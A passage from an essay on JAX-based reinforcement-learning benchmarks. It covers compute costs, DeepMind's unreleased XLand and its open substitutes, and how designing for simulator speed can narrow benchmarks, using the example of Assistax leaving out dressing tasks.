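These figures show that the step count alone would have put such an experiment out of reach with the old software. They are not estimates of how long the run took, because Craftax runs at its own speed and Cornelisse's network, with 14 million parameters, is large for this kind of work. Repeating the experiment ten times at the *minimax* speed would occupy four GPUs for about a month and give error bars for only one method.

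Outside laboratories can't rerun some other experiments on any hardware, because they don't have the environment. In 2021 DeepMind trained agents in XLand, a three-dimensional world with a vast range of generated games, but did not release the world with the results, so outsiders can only build something similar. XLand-MiniGrid applies the same idea to a grid world in JAX, and Kinetix, also in JAX, generates two-dimensional physics puzzles. University groups can use either to test whether a curriculum helps across many different tasks. If their results differ from DeepMind's, however, nobody outside DeepMind can tell whether the method or the world caused the difference.

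### The case for and against convenient benchmarks

Developers of fast simulators argue that speed lets more researchers take part, as Delfosse and colleagues do for JAXtari. The maze suite supports this argument better than most benchmarks do. A student with one GPU can now check a claim that once required a company's cluster or a long wait, and can run enough seeds to get a meaningful result. Tao and Konidaris add that researchers have always developed algorithms on small, quick tasks before moving to large ones.

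The worry is that groups using JAX will stop using benchmarks outside it. Tao and Konidaris themselves note that once a group has its training code in JAX, any other benchmark becomes costly or unavailable to it. First-person worlds were once a leading challenge for the field, but few groups working in JAX took them up, for reasons related to graphics engines and not to whether the problem was still interesting. Allen and Taufer describe a similar pressure from funding, which leads researchers to study what they can get money for instead of what they think matters most.

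Designing for speed can also change what a benchmark includes. Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues (2025) built *Assistax*, a JAX simulator in which a robot helps a person with limited movement. Their physics engine slows down badly when many surfaces touch, so they chose efficiency over realism: they made every object rigid, gave it a simple shape and left out some collisions. The simulator runs up to 412 times as fast as comparable CPU software, and training is up to 25 times as fast.

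Assistax has five tasks: scratching an itch, brushing teeth, feeding, washing an arm and lifting an arm. Assistive Gym, the older and slower benchmark that inspired it, also includes dressing. Dressing requires cloth, which is one of the things Hinckeldey and colleagues left out because it takes too long to simulate. Anyone who has cared for a disabled relative would probably rank dressing among the most important tasks. Researchers who compared their methods only on Assistax could get very good statistics on the other five tasks without learning whether their best method can dress someone.

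This is a reason to keep using some slow benchmarks alongside the fast ones. When maze runs took a week, researchers responded by training five agents instead of ten and reprinting old scores for the baselines, not by testing in richer worlds.
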